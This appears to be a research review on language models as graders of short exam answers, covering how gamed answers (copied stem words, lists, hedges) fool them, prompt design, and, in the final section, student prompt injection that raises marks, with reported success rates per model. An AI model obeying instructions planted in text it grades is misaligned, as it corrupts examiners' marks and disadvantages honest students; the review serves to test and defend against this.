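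### Have newer models taken the same test?

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the NBME experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (January 2025) described the sensitivity of language models to atypical answers as "not well studied", and this still seems to be true for short medical answers. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from graders trained on a particular task to language models that see only a few marked examples. They warn that this shift may reduce agreement with human markers on complex tasks.

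The evidence on genuine answers is better. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* compares ChatGPT-4 with DeepSeek-3 on 2,358 short answers by dental students, which three experts had marked on a 12-point scale. On an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-3 scored 0.87 and ChatGPT-4 scored 0.64. DeepSeek-3 came within one point of the experts on 62% of the answers, and ChatGPT-4 on 44%. GPT-4's seven errors in 100 are therefore probably a poor guide to how a current model would perform, although marking answers out of 12 is harder than marking them right or wrong.

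*Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* tested several newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 902 answers by medical students at Sorbonne University in Paris. Three doctors and each model marked every answer twice, so the design is stronger than NBME's for measuring consistency. But the answers came from past examinations, with no simulated gaming added. A model that agrees closely with doctors on such answers may still give credit for a list, since honest students rarely write one.

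The closest newer test of empty answers comes from school science. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", which is relevant to many science questions but doesn't answer any of them. Qwen 2.5 gave it full credit 4.6% of the time and partial credit another 5%. On a question about two cups of liquid, its feedback praised the one-word answer for explaining that the masses would be the same because the concentrations were the same.

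This is similar to GPT-4's trouble with stem words, as both models gave credit for text with no real answer in it. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Deng and colleagues also supplied a reference answer and used different questions. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, so the result isn't evidence about 2026 models either.

Their prompt is closer to a detection prompt than NBME's. It offered five labels, including "irrelevant" and "non domain", so the label on a rejected answer gave some indication of what was wrong with it. On genuine answers, however, the model agreed with the human label only 57% of the time with five labels, compared with 76% when it chose between correct and incorrect. It often labeled irrelevant answers partially correct.

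Two other papers are more encouraging. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that a scoring system based on a language model penalised off-topic answers heavily, often giving them the lowest possible score. Repeating text generally lowered the score, whereas it had raised scores in earlier systems. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tests vague responses that name several candidates, which are closer to the mixed answers, and the graders still judged these less correct. But language models wrote those responses, which were several sentences long, whereas a medical student's list may be only four words long.

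## Which gamed answers does a language model still accept?

GPT-4 accepted about 15 gamed answers in the NBME test, and all but one either repeated words from the stem or summarized the case. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues describe patterns in its rationales for these marks. In the most distinctive one, GPT-4 worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it. The paper gives examples but no counts, so it isn't clear how common each pattern was.

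### GPT-4's explanations for its wrong marks

The words GPT-4 accepted from the stem were general ones that gave no clue to the disease. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4 predicting the disease from the question and then treating the answer as correct, although it contained no correct information. In the case of the man with tingling fingers, an answer like "ambulance morning temperature" (an invented example) does not identify the disease. But a model that has read about weak limbs and absent reflexes has already predicted "Guillain-Barré syndrome", and it may fail to check whether the student wrote it.

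GPT-4 accepted a summary that listed symptoms instead of giving the answer. The summary was "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension", and the correct answer was "sleep study". The symptoms suggest sleep apnoea, which a doctor would confirm with a sleep study, but the student mentioned neither the condition nor the test. In some rationales, GPT-4 wrote that an answer "matches the expected correct response". The best-performing prompt did not include a correct response, so either GPT-4 had worked one out or these rationales came from one of the other prompts.

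GPT-4 also accepted "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" where the correct answer was "Hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency". The researchers attributed this to the word "hemolysis". GPT-4 may also have inferred the missing cause, since some anti-malaria drugs are well known to trigger hemolysis in people with this deficiency.

In mixed answers, a correct phrase could outweigh the wrong one beside it. For example, GPT-4 treated the wrong diagnosis "rheumatic fever" as irrelevant next to the correct "systemic sclerosis (scleroderma)". The researchers also discuss "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease bronchiectasis", which GPT-4 might accept because it ends with the right condition and the two conditions are similar. A patient can have both conditions at once, so this answer could be a description of one patient or two guesses, and the first reading makes it more acceptable. GPT-4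 accepted only one mixed answer in the reported test, so at least one of these examples must be hypothetical or come from another prompt.

### Errors on honest answers

GPT-4 sometimes rejected genuine answers because of minor misspellings, or because a detail differed slightly from the expected answer although the idea was right. It also accepted vague terms, such as "heart disease" where the correct answer was a specific type of heart disease. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 "prioritizes exact matches", which explains why it rejected misspellings but not why it accepted vague terms. These patterns come from only about seven errors on genuine answers, so they may not reflect a consistent policy.

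ACTA probably handles misspellings better because it had roughly 360 marked answers per question to compare with, and these likely include common misspellings. Vague terms are more worrying because a student can use them deliberately, and GPT-4's acceptance of "heart disease" suggests that a language model could accept such answers.

Other model graders are stricter about vagueness. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language model's marks with human marks on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The model and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The model rejected 15% of the answers the raters accepted, sometimes because an answer was accurate but not specific enough, and accepted only 3% of the answers the raters rejected. So not all language models are lenient towards vague answers, and leniency may depend on the instructions as much as on the model.

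### How far to trust a rationale

GPT-4's rationales may not give the real causes of these errors. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies language models that rank summaries, proposes testing such explanations by keeping the texts the same, changing something that should be irrelevant, and checking whether the ranking or the explanation changes.

A similar experiment could test the explanations of GPT-4's marks. If GPT-4 gave credit because of the word "hemolysis", it should reject the same summary without that word. If GPT-4 credits students with its own diagnosis, it should accept fewer empty answers when it can't see the case. The NBME team tried a prompt without the question but did not publish the results.

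The question stem can change the mark a language model gives. It can help the model recognise symptoms a student has copied, but it can also lead the model to fill in a missing diagnosis and give the student credit for it. ACTA can't credit students with its own diagnosis because it doesn't generate one. A language model with more medical knowledge can fill in more diagnoses, though it may also be better at keeping its own answer separate from the student's.

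### What happens when the grader can see more

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied what a grader could see. The grader scores another model while that model learns to answer questions about images. If the grader is too generous, the model is rewarded for whatever fooled the grader and does it more often.

The grader follows a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. For criteria with a definite answer, it only copies out the answer in the text, and a conventional program compares that with the correct one. If the text contains no answer, the grader should copy out nothing, and the program awards no credit. For the remaining criteria, the grader judges the text directly. It normally isn't given the image, and it isn't given the correct answer when it is only copying.

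Yu and colleagues tested this grader on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 bad ones. The bad answers came in four groups of 250: sensible discussions of the question that never gave a final answer, off-topic answers, plausible but wrong answers, and answers written to mislead the grader. The table shows the false positive rates, which appear to count individual criteria rather than whole answers.

| Version of the grader | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Written to mislead |
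|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Can also see the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Can also see the correct answer | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The image, like the case description in a medical question, gives the grader what it needs to solve the problem itself. Showing the grader the image raised the false positive rate for answers with no conclusion from 11.5% to 14.1%. The researchers suspect that the grader used the image to fill in the missing conclusion. Showing the grader the correct answer raised the rate further, presumably because the grader could copy that answer without finding it in the text.

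These differences are small for groups of 250, and some may be due to chance. But all three changes raised the rate in all four groups, while accuracy on ordinary answers stayed between 94.6% and 95.3%. These results support the explanation of GPT-4's errors better than the rationales do, because the researchers changed what the grader saw and measured the effect on its marks. GPT-4 may still have accepted words from the stem for other reasons, since the researchers used a different model and different questions.

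Most of the deliberately misleading answers sounded authoritative but never stated the result. Others gave good reasoning but the wrong result. In one published example, the question asked only for the name of a machine part, and the answer described what the part does without naming it. A version of the grader that judged the whole text gave full credit because the description fitted, even though its rationale acknowledged that the name was missing. The version that only copied out answers found nothing to copy, so the program gave no credit.

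Yu and colleagues found these types of answer by searching for weaknesses in their own grader, so 18% is closer to a worst case than to what an average student would achieve. The answers are also much longer than a typical short answer in a medical examination. But the researchers had trained this grader for the task. Training raised the share of criteria the model graded correctly on ordinary answers from 71.7% to 95.0%, so a model that is only prompted might also do worse on misleading answers.

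### Answers to a different question

Yu and colleagues' grader rejected nearly all off-topic text, but smaller models given only a prompt have done much worse. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) tested three language models as graders. ELOQUENT is a set of shared tasks for evaluating language models, in which several teams work on the same problem. Each grader received a source text and a question, and rated an answer from 0 to 100. The material included school textbooks, a university lecture and fact-checks of statements by Czech politicians.

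The organisers then altered some of the items by swapping in answers to other questions, shuffling the words of answers, or replacing the source text with an unrelated one. These items should have received ratings close to zero.

| Grader | Unaltered items | Answer to another question | Shuffled answer or wrong source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83 | 59 or 67 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 58 or 59 | 55 |
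| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 26 or 49 | 13 |

The middle column has two figures because the paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which result comes from this test and which from a test with altered questions. With either figure, all three graders gave substantial credit to answers that didn't address the question.

Mistral's average of 55 does not mean that it gave most of the damaged items a middling rating. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for an average *m* is

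√(m · (100 − m))

and ratings reach it only if every one of them is 0 or 100. For Mistral's average of 55.4 this maximum is 49.7, and the actual standard deviation was 49.6. So Mistral gave full marks to about 55% of the damaged items and nothing to the rest. It gave full marks to about 62% of the unaltered items, so the damage made little difference.

Some of these high ratings may be partly deserved, because shuffling barely harms a very short answer, and some answers in the data were as short as "TRUE, SECTION C". The organisers also multiplied all ratings of 1 or less by 100, because the graders sometimes used a scale from 0 to 1. Any rating of 1 out of 100 would therefore have become full marks.

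One team used unedited excerpts from the source text as its reference answers, the closest equivalent here to copying from the stem. The excerpts received an average rating of 70, while answers written by the team's system received 68. The two sets answered different questions, and the excerpts, unlike words copied from a medical case, nearly always contained the relevant information somewhere. Even so, the graders gave credit for overlap with the source without requiring the student to pick out the answer.

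Šindelář and Bojar conclude that their graders confused correctness with similarity of meaning. A language model can therefore share the main weakness of a similarity-based grader, even without being told to compare texts. But the graders were mostly small models that did little or no reasoning before rating, so current large models may do much better.

The graders also disagreed with each other more often on damaged answers. When the organisers sorted the ratings into three bands, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano agreed on 90% of expert-written answers but only 65% of swapped ones. The organisers suggest treating disagreement as a warning sign, but this wouldn't always work, since the two graders agreed on 85% of items in which the words of the question were shuffled.

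### Which answers are hard for a model to mark?

Even without gaming, some answers are much harder for a language model to mark than others. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, studied this with item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the candidates are 17 language models, and each student answer is a test question that a model gets right if it chooses the same label as a human expert. The probability that it does so is:

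P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b + u))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the answer, and *u* allows for a model being unusually good or bad at marking a particular question. When *u* is 0, a model is right 50% of the time if its ability equals the difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

The researchers used two sets of science answers with five possible labels and divided each set into fifths by difficulty. They counted an answer as hard if most of the models being tested mislabelled it, so accuracy on the hardest fifth was bound to be low. On the hardest fifth of the first set, Gemma-3-12B chose the right label for 16.6% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B for 2.1%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

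As difficulty increased, the models more often chose "partially correct" for answers that experts had labelled correct, contradictory or irrelevant. They also often marked hard answers as correct when these were only partially correct. This second error would help a student who writes something vague or incomplete. The study doesn't show how the models would mark answers if they could choose only right or wrong.

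Answers were harder to mark if they followed less clearly from the reference answer, seemed to contradict it, or were unlike other students' answers. These relationships were modest. The strongest was between difficulty and how clearly an answer followed from the reference. Its correlation was −0.30 in one set and −0.26 in the other, which accounts for at most 9% of the variation in difficulty. Answer length made almost no difference.

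Gamed answers are also unlike most students' answers, so they may be among the harder ones for a language model to score. This is a prediction for current models, because Cong and colleagues didn't include simulated gaming and their largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

### What each kind of grader catches and misses

No study has tested all these types of gamed answer on both kinds of grader. The table combines the medical results with those from the other subjects.

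| Gamed answer | Similarity-based grader (ACTA, before adversarial training) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed with wrong ones | often accepts | GPT-4 rejects nearly all |
| Summary of the case | accepts some | GPT-4 accepts a few |
| Words from the stem | accepts a few | GPT-4 accepts some |
| Vague category, such as "heart disease" | not tested | GPT-4 accepts some |
| Authoritative text that never states the result | not tested | a specially trained grader accepts some |
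| Answer to a different question | not tested | small models often accept, a specially trained grader rarely |

A plausible explanation for the difference is that ACTA rewards closeness to a correct answer, while a language model checks for conflict with the expected answer. A list that includes "myasthenia gravis" conflicts with "Guillain-Barré syndrome", so a model that identifies the diagnosis can reject the list. Symptoms copied from the case, "heart disease" and a long description of the right machine part are all compatible with the correct answer, so the model has to detect that something is missing.

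This would also make long answers risky, since they contain more material that fits. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, lists a bias toward long answers among the known weaknesses of language models as judges. A length limit would rule out some evasive answers, but a student can copy three words from a stem or write "heart disease" within any limit.

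## How much does the prompt change the result?

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tried three prompts with GPT-4 but published results for only one, so nobody outside the NBME team can tell how much the prompt affected its marks. In experiments on other subjects, some prompt changes barely affected the marking, while others ruined it. Showing the model a correct answer usually helped, but adding a sentence about withholding credit made some models give nearly every student zero. Few of these experiments included gamed answers, so much of what they suggest about gaming is inferred from how models mark ordinary work.

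### The three NBME prompts

All three prompts asked GPT-4 to score a student's answer. They differed in what else GPT-4 could see.

| GPT-4 also saw | How it could mark the answer | Likely weakness with gamed answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Work out the diagnosis and compare | May credit the student with its own diagnosis |
| The question and examples of correct answers | Compare with the examples and check against the case | May give credit for containing or resembling an example |
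| Examples of correct answers only | Compare with the examples | Can't recognise words copied from the case |

When the prompt includes the question but no reference answers, GPT-4 has to work out the diagnosis itself, which requires medical knowledge. Reference answers remove that need, but they also let GPT-4 grade by matching the student's answer against them. If the reference is "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and the student lists that and two other diseases, a model that only looks for the reference in the answer will find it. Without the question, GPT-4 is in nearly the same position as ACTA, although it can still recognize that the student has listed several diagnoses.

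References could also help against gaming. "Ambulance morning temperature" looks nothing like "Guillain-Barré syndrome", so a model that sees the reference may be less likely to fill in the diagnosis itself and give the student credit for it. However, showing Yu and colleagues' grader the correct answer raised its false positive rate, though on a different task.

The question-only prompt did best overall, but a prompt with references might have accepted fewer gamed answers while rejecting more honest ones with unusual wording, or the reverse.

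The test was also too small to separate similar prompts. A second prompt might correct five errors in a set of 100 answers and introduce none, but a split that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time even if the two prompts were equally good. The published prompt made only one error on mixed answers, so no other prompt could have shown a clear improvement there.

### Does a reference answer make marking more accurate?

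The most direct comparison comes from *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), in which five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. The researchers averaged the five models' marks and measured the error as a fraction of the marks available. The error was 0.127 when the models were not given a solution and 0.083 when they were.

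All of this improvement came from answers that didn't deserve full marks. On the 652 answers that did, the error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it, so on the other 499 it must have fallen from about 0.19 to about 0.08. Gamed answers belong in this second group, which gives some reason to expect that including a solution would help against them. But the prompt with the solution also included an instruction to be strict, which may explain some of the improvement.

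Other studies also found that models grade too generously without a reference. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the reference gave GPT-5.2 a strong bias towards high marks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) graded a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken at a Saudi university. Out of 35 marks, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite gave on average 1.78 too few with the reference solution and 3.30 too many without it.

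The effect depends on how strict the model already is. In the same study, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked 7.35 points too low with the reference, and removing it cut the average error by about 3 marks. On a second exam, removing the reference made almost no difference to this model. Among the NBME's genuine answers, GPT-4 seems to have rejected more right ones than it accepted wrong ones, so references may have made it stricter when it needed to be more lenient. That would explain why the team preferred the question-only prompt, though they don't give a reason.

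### What if the reference is wrong or incomplete?

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models deliberately false solutions, for example with a sign flipped or a number ten times too large. The average error rose to 0.316, well above the error with no solution. The models often gave almost no credit to correct answers that didn't match the false solution.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite. The researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones and told the models to mark by the reference regardless. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The researchers conclude that models disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

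GPT-4o probably scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers that conflicted with either the reference or its own knowledge, which would reconcile the two results. Half of the answers matched the false reference and should have passed, and the other half gave the true answer and should have failed. A model that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, while one that ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge would have scored 0%. Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference, which is consistent with this explanation.

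This makes gaming harder, because a fake answer has to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. But it may disadvantage honest students if the answer key contains a mistake. Newer models may handle such conflicts better, since GPT-5's accuracy in the same test fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. However, *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging answers against a supplied key, and argues from other tests that GPT-5.2 may still have the problem.

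Incomplete reference answers are probably more common in medical exams than false ones. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) used three language models to mark short answers, with instructions to accept differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing but never synonyms. During development, the researchers noticed that many of the tested models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. A grader with those instructions would reject a medical synonym such as "Landry's paralysis" unless the list included it.

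Supplying several reference answers helps somewhat. In *MORQA* (2025), a study of answers to medical questions, using two or three expert references instead of one generally raised the correlation between model and human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points. The gain was inconsistent on one dataset about skin conditions, where the reference answers varied widely.

### Can hedging fool a model that has the reference?

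*Gaming the Answer Matcher* tested this in January 2026. Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The researchers dropped questions that make no sense without the answer options, which left 198 from GPQA and 3,367 from MMLU-Pro.

Each student model wrote a plain answer of three or four sentences to every question and three gamed ones:

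- a verbose answer of 10 to 15 sentences
- a self-contradicting answer, which gave the option that seemed most correct near the beginning and the least correct one near the end, and presented both as valid
- a hedged answer, kept vague and, if the model was unsure, with several candidates

GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B then graded the responses. Each model's input included the question, the reference and the response. The prompt described the grader as strict and instructed it to judge only whether the response matched the reference, not whether it was correct. This setup closely resembles the NBME prompt that included both the question and correct answers.

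Gamed answers generally scored lower than plain ones. Length didn't help, and neither did putting the right option first and contradicting it later. The paper's most detailed results are for hedged answers to GPQA questions. This table shows how often hedging succeeded, with ranges covering both student models and both calculation and non-calculation questions.

| Grader | Success when marking correct or incorrect | Success when marking from 0 to 1 |
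|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1% to 3.8% | 32.6% to 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8% to 6.5% | 20.7% to 34.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8% to 9.4% | 17.4% to 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% to 7.6% | 13.0% to 28.3% |

The two columns define success differently. When the grader could only choose correct or incorrect, hedging succeeded if the plain answer had failed and the hedged one passed. On the scale from 0 to 1, any rise counted as a success, even from 0.2 to 0.3, although both scores would fail with a pass mark of 0.5. The researchers conclude that correct-or-incorrect marking is more robust. This may well be true, but the success rates exaggerate the difference. Applying a pass mark to the scores from 0 to 1 would give a fair comparison.

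The rates also understate how often hedging turns a failing answer into a passing one, because their denominator includes questions on which the plain answer had already passed. If half of the plain answers had passed, a success rate of 9.4% would mean that hedging worked on about 19% of the failures.

Hedging lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all eight GPQA comparisons. It slightly raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller student model, in seven of eight, by at most 0.22 standard deviations. Still, hedging is mainly a tactic for students who don't know the answer, so a grader that is safe against a strong student's hedging may be less safe against a weak student's.

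Gemma, the smallest grader, gave far higher marks than the others on GPQA and occasionally passed every answer in a group, which is implausible for such hard questions. This makes its success rates hard to interpret. If a grader accepts every plain answer, hedging can't turn a failure into a pass, so the success rate is 0% however bad the grader is. The 0% in the table is Gemma's and may have arisen this way. The lowest rate for any other grader was 1.1%.

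### Why the NBME team may still have been right

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* also found that models marked more strictly with a reference than without one. This seems to contradict the NBME team's preference for a prompt without references, but both findings could be correct.

One reason is that the questions differ in difficulty. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that small models often can't answer, so without a reference they have little basis for rejecting a confident wrong answer. GPT-4 could probably diagnose most of the patients in an exam for medical students, so a reference would add little.

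Stricter marking improves accuracy when a grader accepts too many wrong answers and reduces it when the grader rejects too many right ones. An examination board can't settle the matter from these two studies and would have to try its own questions with and without references, counting errors on honest and gamed answers separately.

The hedged answers also differ from the medical lists. In one published example, the plain answer stated that the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion are one-ninth those of hydrogen. The hedged version was vague but listed no alternatives, saying only that the wavelengths are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". Every mixed answer in the NBME test contained the correct diagnosis, which makes such answers harder to reject if the grader is looking for a match.

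### Does it help to state a rule about lists?

NBME's guidelines count a list that mixes right and wrong diagnoses as incorrect, and an examiner can write this rule in the prompt. Graders for other tests use different rules. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces part of the widely used grading prompt for *SimpleQA*, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. That prompt allows hedging and guessing under certain conditions, one of which is that the answer fully includes the correct one. Under the prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an answer that presents several different candidates is incorrect. "Guillain-Barré syndrome, or possibly myasthenia gravis" fails under the second rule but might pass under the first.

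With the stricter rule, the grader in *Why Don't You Know?* agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of the single-answer questions they both marked, so a language model can apply such a rule well. But how much the rule itself contributes is still unknown, because the researchers didn't try the same prompt without it, and the agreement figure covers ordinary answers, few of which may have been lists.

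Examiners can find out where a rule is unclear before they use it. For *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues graded each answer ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. They then read the answers whose grades varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, hedges and soft refusals. An examination board could do the same with mixed answers and add a sentence to the prompt for each kind that gets inconsistent grades.

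General demands for strictness are riskier. Habibullah and colleagues tried a preamble that told the model to act as a harsh teaching assistant, award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Under this preamble, 14 of 17 open models were off by at least 8 marks out of 35 on average, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. Two human graders of the same exam differed by 2.61 marks on average. The error of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also rose, but only from 2.43 to 4.43 marks.

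The two instructions about withholding credit caused most of the increase in error. Calling the assistant "fair" instead of "harsh" while leaving those instructions in place changed the error by only about 1 to 2 marks. The sentence about partial credit contradicted the rubric, which awarded partial credit, but the tests didn't show that this conflict caused the failures. On the second exam, where most models had been too generous, the same preamble improved seven of the 17 models.

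For medical questions marked right or wrong, a rule about lists should be safer than a general instruction to be harsh, because there is no partial credit for it to contradict and it covers one specific fault. But it could still lead a model to reject honest answers that merely look like lists, such as a diagnosis followed by its abbreviation.

### Worked examples and reasoning

*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts for six models that marked homework in a bioinformatics course. The models did best when the prompt included both a rubric and worked examples, which are student answers shown with the marks they should get. They were stricter with only the rubric and too generous with only the examples.

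Adding examples of mistakes to a prompt can be especially useful. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of factual questions in Korean, reports that its grader often labelled irrelevant or garbled answers "not attempted" when they should have been "incorrect". After three kinds of counter-example were added to the prompt, agreement with human experts on this distinction rose from 75.3% to 97.6%, though this was checked on only one model's output. Neither label earns credit, so the examples made the grader better at describing what was wrong with an answer but didn't change the marks. A grader needs that ability to tell a gamed answer from an honest mistake.

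An obvious example to add to the prompt for catching gamed answers is a list of diagnoses that includes the right one but is marked incorrect. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on short medical answers.

Letting a model reason before it gives a mark has had mixed results. In Habibullah and colleagues' study, it closed about three quarters of the gap between Gemini Flash-Lite's error of 3.34 marks and the best model's 1.64. With the harsh preamble, it reduced Flash-Lite's error from 5.75 to 3.73. Yeadon and colleagues found in a pilot that asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step could reduce its error. A separate DeepSeek model that always reasons before it answers showed less improvement, and sometimes did worse than the ordinary model without reasoning.

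Lee and colleagues also found that a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B followed swapped references much better than the ordinary version, with 85.2% accuracy on the science questions compared with 49.3%. But asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving them examples or more detailed instructions. Reasoning learned in training may therefore help more than reasoning prompted by instructions, although the DeepSeek result goes against this.

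What the model reasons about probably matters too. If it diagnoses the patient first, it has the right answer in its own text before it looks at the student's, which could encourage it to credit students with its own diagnosis, as GPT-4 did. Starting with what the student wrote would avoid this, and would resemble Yu and colleagues' grader, which copied out the student's answer before a program checked it.

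### Asking for a gaming flag as well as a mark

Researchers can prompt a model to judge whether an answer looks gamed as well as to mark it. In *Can GPT Detect Gaming the System in Text Replays?*, Maier and Baker (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to detect gaming directly, but they studied a different kind, in which pupils try to succeed by exploiting the software instead of learning the material. They tested the models on 1,050 logs from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. Each log listed a school pupil's actions, with the responses, whether they were correct and the time between them. Human coders had labelled 59 of the logs as gaming.

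The researchers varied whether the prompt described ten known gaming patterns, whether it asked for an explanation, and how many labelled examples it included. Adding examples helped up to six, but not beyond that. The table shows agreement with the human labels at one temperature setting, with six examples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
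| No patterns, no explanation | 0.087 | 0.110 |
| Explanation only | 0.091 | 0.119 |
| Patterns only | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Patterns and explanation | 0.113 | 0.119 |

Describing the patterns helped GPT-3.5 somewhat and GPT-4 hardly at all. When the prompt contained the patterns, also asking for an explanation lowered agreement slightly. GPT-3.5 reached 0.171, the best result in the study, with the patterns alone and a lower temperature. An older detector that experts had designed by hand for another tutoring system had reached 0.256 on the same data.

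Even GPT-3.5's best result was too inaccurate to use for accusing anyone of gaming. It caught 36 of the 59 gaming logs but also flagged about 198 of the 991 others, so only about 15% of its flags were right. Maier and Baker suggest that the models' training data contained little text resembling such logs. A list of diagnoses is ordinary language and should be easier to recognise, and newer models may do better on both tasks. The study is evidence that describing a behaviour in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will detect it, but it is a weaker guide to how well models would do on medical answers.

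Whether the prompt asks for the flag or the mark first could also affect the mark. A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so a flag that comes first can influence the mark, and a model that wrongly flags an honest answer might then reject it. Asking for the mark first prevents this, unless the model has already considered gaming in its reasoning. Using a separate prompt for each would avoid the problem at roughly twice the cost.

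The two outputs may also disagree. Habibullah and colleagues manually checked two runs that used the harsh preamble and found that some submissions scored zero even though the rationale listed partial credit. These made up 20% of the zero scores in one run and 43% in the other. An answer flagged as a list but marked correct would be a similar contradiction, and a simple program could find such cases for a human to read.

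### An illustrative prompt

The following prompt combines these ideas for questions that ask for one diagnosis. It is illustrative and untested.

> Mark one answer to a medical examination question as correct or incorrect.
>
> Question: [case and question]
> Accepted answers: [several, in different wordings]
> Student's answer: [answer]
>
> 1. Copy out every diagnosis the student's answer names. If it names none, write "none". Do not add anything the student left out.
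> 2. If you wrote "none", or if the answer offers competing diagnoses, mark it incorrect, even if one of them is right.
> 3. Otherwise, mark it correct if the diagnosis means the same as an accepted answer. Allow synonyms, abbreviations and minor misspellings. Do not accept a broader category, such as "heart disease" for a particular heart disease.
> 4. Then, without changing the mark, choose one description: single diagnosis, list of candidates, words from the case or a summary of it, too vague, or other.

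The first step makes the model commit to what the student wrote before it compares anything. The third step lets the model accept "Landry's paralysis" even if the list of accepted answers lacks it. The prompt does not protect against an answer that contains instructions to the grader.

The second step is the hardest to word. It doesn't settle ambiguous answers such as "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease bronchiectasis". "Hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency" names a problem and its cause, which are not competing answers. A question that asks for the next test instead of a diagnosis, like the one whose answer is "sleep study", would need a different first step. An examiner would probably have to adapt these lines for each type of question, and sometimes for a single question.

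## Can an answer manipulate the model that grades it?

An answer can manipulate the model that grades it if that model is a language model that sets the mark. A student can add instructions to the grading model that are meant to change the mark, which researchers call prompt injection. In published tests, the effect ranged from almost nothing on some of the strongest models to a higher mark for every answer on a small one. The defences tested so far block many attempts, but none reliably stops every kind of attack.

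### Why only the language model is exposed

An examiner who grades with a language model puts the marking instructions, the question and the student's answer into one prompt, which the model processes as a single stream of text. The model is trained to follow instructions in ordinary language, and an instruction's wording doesn't show whether the examiner or the student wrote it.

ACTA has no step that could carry out an instruction, so adding an instruction to award full marks only moves the answer's embedding, most likely away from those of the correct answers. Tricks that involve no instruction, such as the trigger phrases Filighera and colleagues found, can still fool other kinds of grader.

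### How often injected text raises a mark

In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) at Michigan State University tested prompt injection on 100 genuine student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five language models graded the answers with and without the injected text. The simulated attacker is a student who submits once, has never seen the grader's prompt and reuses the same text for every question.

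The added texts were commands written by hand, commands refined by another language model, or long series of fake marking examples. The fake examples contain no command but condition the grader to give generous marks. On average, marks rose in 56.9% of cases.

Both kinds of command raised the marks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in fewer than 10% of cases in every subject, and in several tests its average mark fell. The fake examples raised its marks in 20% to 72% of cases, depending on the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a higher mark to every answer that contained a hand-written command.

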